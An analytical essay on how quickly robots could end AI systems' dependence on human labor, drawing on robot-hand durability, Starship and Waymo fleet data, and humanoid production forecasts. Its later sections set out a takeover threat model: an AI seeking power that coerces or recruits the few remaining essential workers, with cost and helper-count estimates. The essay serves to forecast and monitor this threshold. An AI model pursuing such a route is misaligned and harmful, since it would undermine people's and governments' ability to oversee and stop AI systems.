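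If AI systems had to run without human labor, the cost of robot hands would matter less than whether robots could replace them faster than they wore them out. A person can assemble an ORCA hand in under eight hours. A robot working for eight hours at one grasp every three seconds would use about 9,600 grasps. At that rate, a hand good for 300,000 grasps could assemble about 30 replacements, while one that failed after 5,000 could not finish the first. This estimate excludes making the parts, including the 16 to 20 tiny motors in a typical high-end hand. A few European suppliers lead the market for these motors, and cheaper Chinese versions still lag at the smallest sizes.

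In his conversation with Cotra, Lee says that if AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could get by with ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. He thinks it would need far more, so motors that wore out after a week would be a serious problem.

### One problem or several

Each of the missing qualities already exists in some robot hand. Robonaut 2, an older design with its motors in the forearm, could press with about 2.25 kilograms of force at the fingertip, and the Awiwi hand survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer. Cotra asks whether somebody could build a great hand for $100 million, and whether the obstacle is knowledge or profit. The knowledge seems to exist for any single quality, but combining them is difficult because the parts must fit in the same small space. Motors inside the fingers make a hand easy to control, but they get hot and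 can't push very hard. Motors in the forearm allow more strength, but the tendons that connect them to the fingers rub and go slack. Every added sensor brings another wire that can break.

Improving one quality of a robot hand sometimes improves another. In simulations reported in *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026), a human-shaped hand with full touch sensing pressed on the object it was turning with a total of 10.3 newtons, compared with 13.5 newtons without touch sensing. A hand that grips more gently should wear out more slowly. On real hardware, a symmetric hand completed 32 percent more rotations than the human-shaped one. Companies that train robots on recordings of people therefore face a dilemma, because the hand that learns best from those recordings may not be the best hand for the job.

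Different hardware limits hold back different tasks. Robots need better touch to handle hidden connectors, strong arms that can brace themselves to handle power cables on poles, and quick contact sensing along with better prediction to handle wire harnesses. Software alone could automate much of the handling on factory benches, but it would not supply the sensors and arms that these tasks require.

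Durability comes closest to being a limit shared by all jobs, because every job wears hands out. But some jobs wear them out much faster than others. If the loads are similar, a hand rated for 300,000 grasps lasts about a month at 10,000 grasps a day, but well over a year on a repair robot that makes 500 a day. Longer-lasting hands would therefore let robots take on jobs one after another, starting with those that need the fewest and lightest grasps.

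## From a capable robot to the end of dependence on human labor

Suppose a company builds a robot that can splice cable, repair a vacuum pump and pack quartz about as well as a person. AI systems would still need people until companies had built millions of these robots, moved them to where the work is and could keep them working. In the shared-cause model, this time is part of each task's delay. If the delay were the same for every task, dependence would end later but just as abruptly. It would end gradually if, for example, robots reached Taiwan's chip plants years before they reached a mine in Chile.

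### After the prototype

Lee describes a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions. Once someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

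Reliability matters because somebody has to deal with each failure. Suppose every robot gets stuck once an hour and a person needs six minutes to free it. One person can look after ten robots, and a fleet of 30 million needs three million helpers on duty at all times. If the robots get stuck only once every 100 hours, 30,000 helpers are enough. AI could give some of this help remotely, such as choosing a way around an obstacle, but a robot lying in a ditch needs a person or another robot to pull it out.

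Robots could also repair one another, but this would take up some of their working time. If each robot needs ten hours of another robot's labor for every 100 hours it works, the fleet spends a tenth of its time on upkeep, and if each needs 100 hours, the fleet has no time for anything else.

Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels, if production of good robots doubled every year from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts to grow, but said this doesn't solve the repair problem.

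Finally, companies have to install the robots at each site. Binder notes that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands slowly because it must map each new city and build custom software for it. He thinks a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need that preparation. A larger fleet also needs remote operators for difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain the cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*.

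### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Lee bases his caution partly on a visit to George Mason University in Virginia about six years before his conversation with Cotra. Sidewalk robots from Starship Technologies were delivering lunch there at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make them reliable, the labor needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

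Starship had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, which draws on The Economist. On average, the fleet doubled about every 20 months. The company says its staff now have to help the robots about 87 percent less often per kilometer. In January 2026 it planned to have 12,000 robots by 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*.

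In June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would focus on delivering groceries and hot food. It left all 60 of its US campuses and took back 1,200 robots, about 40 percent of its fleet. Starship expected its grocery business to grow tenfold in two years, but CampusIDNews' *Starship robots exit higher ed* explains that robots are expensive and that making many more takes time. The quickest way to get more robots was to move them from campuses.

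By August, a rival called Avride had announced that its robots would serve more than 25 campuses, including George Mason (Woolsey, 2026, *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus*). Installation can therefore be quick where robots are available and the site has already hosted similar machines. A power company that had never used a general-purpose robot would probably need longer.

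Waymo has grown much faster. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Growth seems to have slowed after that, since the September figure was still "more than half a million". In October 2025 the company planned to reach one million a week by the end of 2026, according to Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next* (2025).

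Waymo's fleet is also behind schedule. It had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, and the company wanted 8,000 by the end of that year. It is aiming for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Uber completed 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or about 260 million a week, roughly 500 for every Waymo ride.

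Regulators' data show that Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Repair robots would also lose working time if they had to travel between scattered jobs, so a fleet would need more robots than the hours of repair work suggest.

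Starship and Waymo each do one job, and they compete with inexpensive human labor. A robot that could do most manual work would attract far more investment. Their experience is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to run robots in the real world than of how fast factories could build robots if nearly every employer wanted one.

### How fast factories could build robots

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). Production had doubled about every six months since 2022, and extrapolating that rate gives about 64,000 robots for 2026. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend much, because it started from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

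Some humanoids work in factories, but on narrow tasks. Apollo robots sort parts at Mercedes-Benz, and other humanoids plug in battery cables at CATL. Binder notes that Figure and 1X have opened factories that can make about 10,000 robots a year, and that both companies plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. He advises scepticism about such plans, since Tesla missed its promise of 10,000 robots for 2025.

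Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume money would be plentiful and ordinary human managers and workers would run the expansion. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western companies could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would need 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

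Most parts would not limit humanoid production. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they don't need a cleanroom and their tolerances are measured in micrometers.

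Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Wartime production supports some of this optimism. In the Second World War, growth in American tank output rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and synthetic rubber output grew 4.7-fold a year from almost nothing. But none of the cases that Denain and Rivière collected grew tenfold a year. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a participant who had considered five years of tenfold annual growth conceded that even wartime production had not quite achieved that rate.

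Suppose that replacing the people in AI's supply chain took 30 million humanoids. If factories made 3 million in 2031 and doubled their output every year, they would pass 30 million in total during 2034. If they started with 10 million, they would reach it at the end of 2032. Those dates are five to seven years after the breakthrough, and they don't account for replacing worn-out robots, which could become a serious burden. A fleet of 30 million would need 30 million new robots a year to stay the same size if each lasted one year, or 6 million if each lasted five.

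### How long the expansion would take

Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt capable systems within a couple of years, partly because companies will already have automated much of the supply chain with earlier AI systems if the last abilities take several more years to develop. She expects them to fit newer systems into the same workflows quickly.

This seems plausible for AI laboratories and chip designers, whose work is mostly software, but less convincing for power companies and mines. Cotra's remark that the AI industry is not heavily regulated does not apply to the electricity grid, which the industry depends on, and buying a supplier would not speed up permits. The adoption period she estimates also begins only once AI systems can do the work, and a robot that works in a demonstration but breaks down every week would not meet that condition.

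Binder modeled the transition with American input-output data grouped into 71 sectors. In his scenario, AGI arrives when there are few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. At first the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people, because investors would compete for everything needed to build robots.

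Binder's figure for robots is more optimistic than that of Denain and Rivière, who consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years, although growth rates from past surges in demand would give 10 to 30 million. Some of the difference arises because Binder counts all kinds of machines, not just humanoids. His model also has only 71 sectors, too few to show a shortage of one kind of gear. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show such an expansion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

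In an analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double their own number. A factory worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. They lengthen their estimate to between one and two years because companies would have to build new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace engineers and managers. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

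| Estimate | Starting point | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI systems can do every task in their own production | The AI industry adopts them widely | No more than a couple of years |
| Binder | AGI exists but few robots do | Production reaches tens of millions of robots | A few years |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | Factories make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, perhaps 10 million | Three years |
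| Lee | A prototype has all the abilities of a person | 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots are in use | 10 to 20 years |

These estimates are closer than they look, because they have different starting and finishing points. Davidson and Hadshar say that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, and going to a billion takes a little over 13. At one doubling a year, that is 10 to 13 years, which is within Lee's range. His forecast would therefore require robot production to grow far faster than Starship has.

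Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the fleet, as it would if robots followed the learning curve of the whole economy, ten doublings would take about five and a half years. By the end, the fleet would be doubling every six weeks, far faster than anyone can build a factory today.

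### The people who remain

Davidson and Hadshar think AI would direct human workers before it could replace them. This doesn't require any advance in robotics. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and tell them how to do it better. It could also coordinate hundreds of people on one project and change the plan as they worked.

They estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold in this stage. Better guidance might make the average worker twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. The factors are rough, and the estimate assumes that the supply of machines and materials would grow enough to match the extra labor. In the next stage, robots would gradually take over the physical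 work, and people would keep the tasks at which they had the greatest advantage. Eventually robots would do all the work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar add a third stage, in which molecule-sized machines do the building, but by then AI would no longer depend on people.

Binder also expects people to do the hardest tasks during the expansion, and suggests that plugging in cables in the dark may be one of the last things people do better. His claim that output could still grow 20-fold if people kept one task in 20 comes from simple arithmetic. If people must do a share $h$ of the labor behind each unit of output, a fixed workforce can support

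$$\frac{\text{output after automation}}{\text{output before}} = \frac{1}{h}.$$

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units. If machines take over 95 percent of the labor, each unit needs a twentieth as much human labor, so the same 100 workers can make 2,000 units. This assumes that all 100 can switch to the remaining tasks and that there are enough machines to do the other 95 percent.

Reaching that limit could take longer than it seems. On Binder's schedule, electricity generation would quadruple in six years. If it then doubled every year, it would reach 20 times today's level a little more than eight years after AGI arrived. People would still be essential then unless somebody had automated the last tasks sooner.

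Lee's point about the mine in Chile affects the calculation, which treats workers as one pool. A waiter in Ohio who loses his job to a robot isn't available in Chile unless he moves. AI guidance could let someone who already lives near the mine do the work without years of training, but it doesn't solve the problem of distance. If people spent half their paid time traveling or waiting for something to go wrong, the limit would fall from 20-fold to 10-fold, which would still be enormous growth.

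Scattered tasks matter much more for the number of people AI needs. Keeping one person at a site at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If 100,000 mines, substations and factories each needed someone there around the clock, AI would depend on 420,000 people, even if each of them had only ten minutes of real work a day. Sites close together could share people, which would lower that number, but a remote mine would still need its own crew.

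### Why thousands matter before zero

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks it matters a great deal whether that number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI that wanted to seize power would not have to wait for the number to reach zero if it could coerce or recruit the few people it still needed.

A smaller workforce would be easier to pay and recruit. At $100,000 a year each, 30 million workers would cost $3 trillion annually, a sum nobody could spend secretly. Three thousand workers would cost $300 million, which a large company could pay. If one person in 10,000 wanted to help an AI take over, there would be about 800,000 willing helpers in the world, far too few to run today's supply chain but more than 250 times as many as a supply chain with 3,000 jobs would need.

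The helpers would still have to be in the right places with the right skills. Skills would be less of an obstacle during the stage in which AI directs human workers, because an AI could replace a striking technician with someone less skilled who follows its instructions through an earpiece. People could therefore lose much of their bargaining power while millions still had essential jobs. Being spread across many countries would still protect them, since an AI that needed 3,000 people at 700 sites in 50 countries would have to control them under many different governments. If the 3,000 worked at five large industrial sites, one government or company could control them all.

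A small essential workforce has some advantages for everyone else. A government could protect a few thousand workers more easily than tens of millions, and those workers could stop the AI's supply chain by refusing to work, but only if they are free to refuse. Binder raises a related worry about human rulers. He thinks governments' need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability. A state that could run its factories and army without most of its people would have less reason to listen to them.

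### Counting jobs and counting needs

The number of people that AI needs could fall well before the number it employs does. Imagine that 20 million general-purpose robots are folding laundry and stacking shelves, while people still do all the work on power lines. If everybody died, AI systems might be able to move those robots to the grid, provided the robots could learn line work quickly, self-driving trucks could carry them there, and the grid stayed up until they arrived. In that case, AI might have become self-sufficient before any line worker lost a job.

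Employment figures could therefore fail to show that the threshold had been crossed, especially if one robot model could do many kinds of work. A useful measure would include the number of general-purpose robots outside AI's supply chain and how quickly their owners could reassign them. If robots needed months of training for each new job, employment figures would be a much better guide.

Deployment would be easier to track if robot operators published how many hours their machines run between human interventions and how many people they employ per 1,000 robots. Starship's 87 percent reduction is the sort of figure that would help, but it comes from the company and covers only one kind of robot. It would also help to know what share of their humanoids buyers use for productive work.

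Orders for precision reducers might give earlier warning. Manufacturers would need more of them before they could make millions of robots, so reducer output could rise sharply a year or more before robot output did. Epoch AI has published questions on robotics with Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the forecasts could show whether expectations were changing.

Cotra suggests starting with individual companies and asking, for example, how much of the physical work at TSMC is already automated. Such a survey could record how many people have to be at each site, how long the site could run without them, and how long a replacement would take to train. Training time would show whether AI guidance was making the workers easier to replace, even if their number stayed the same.
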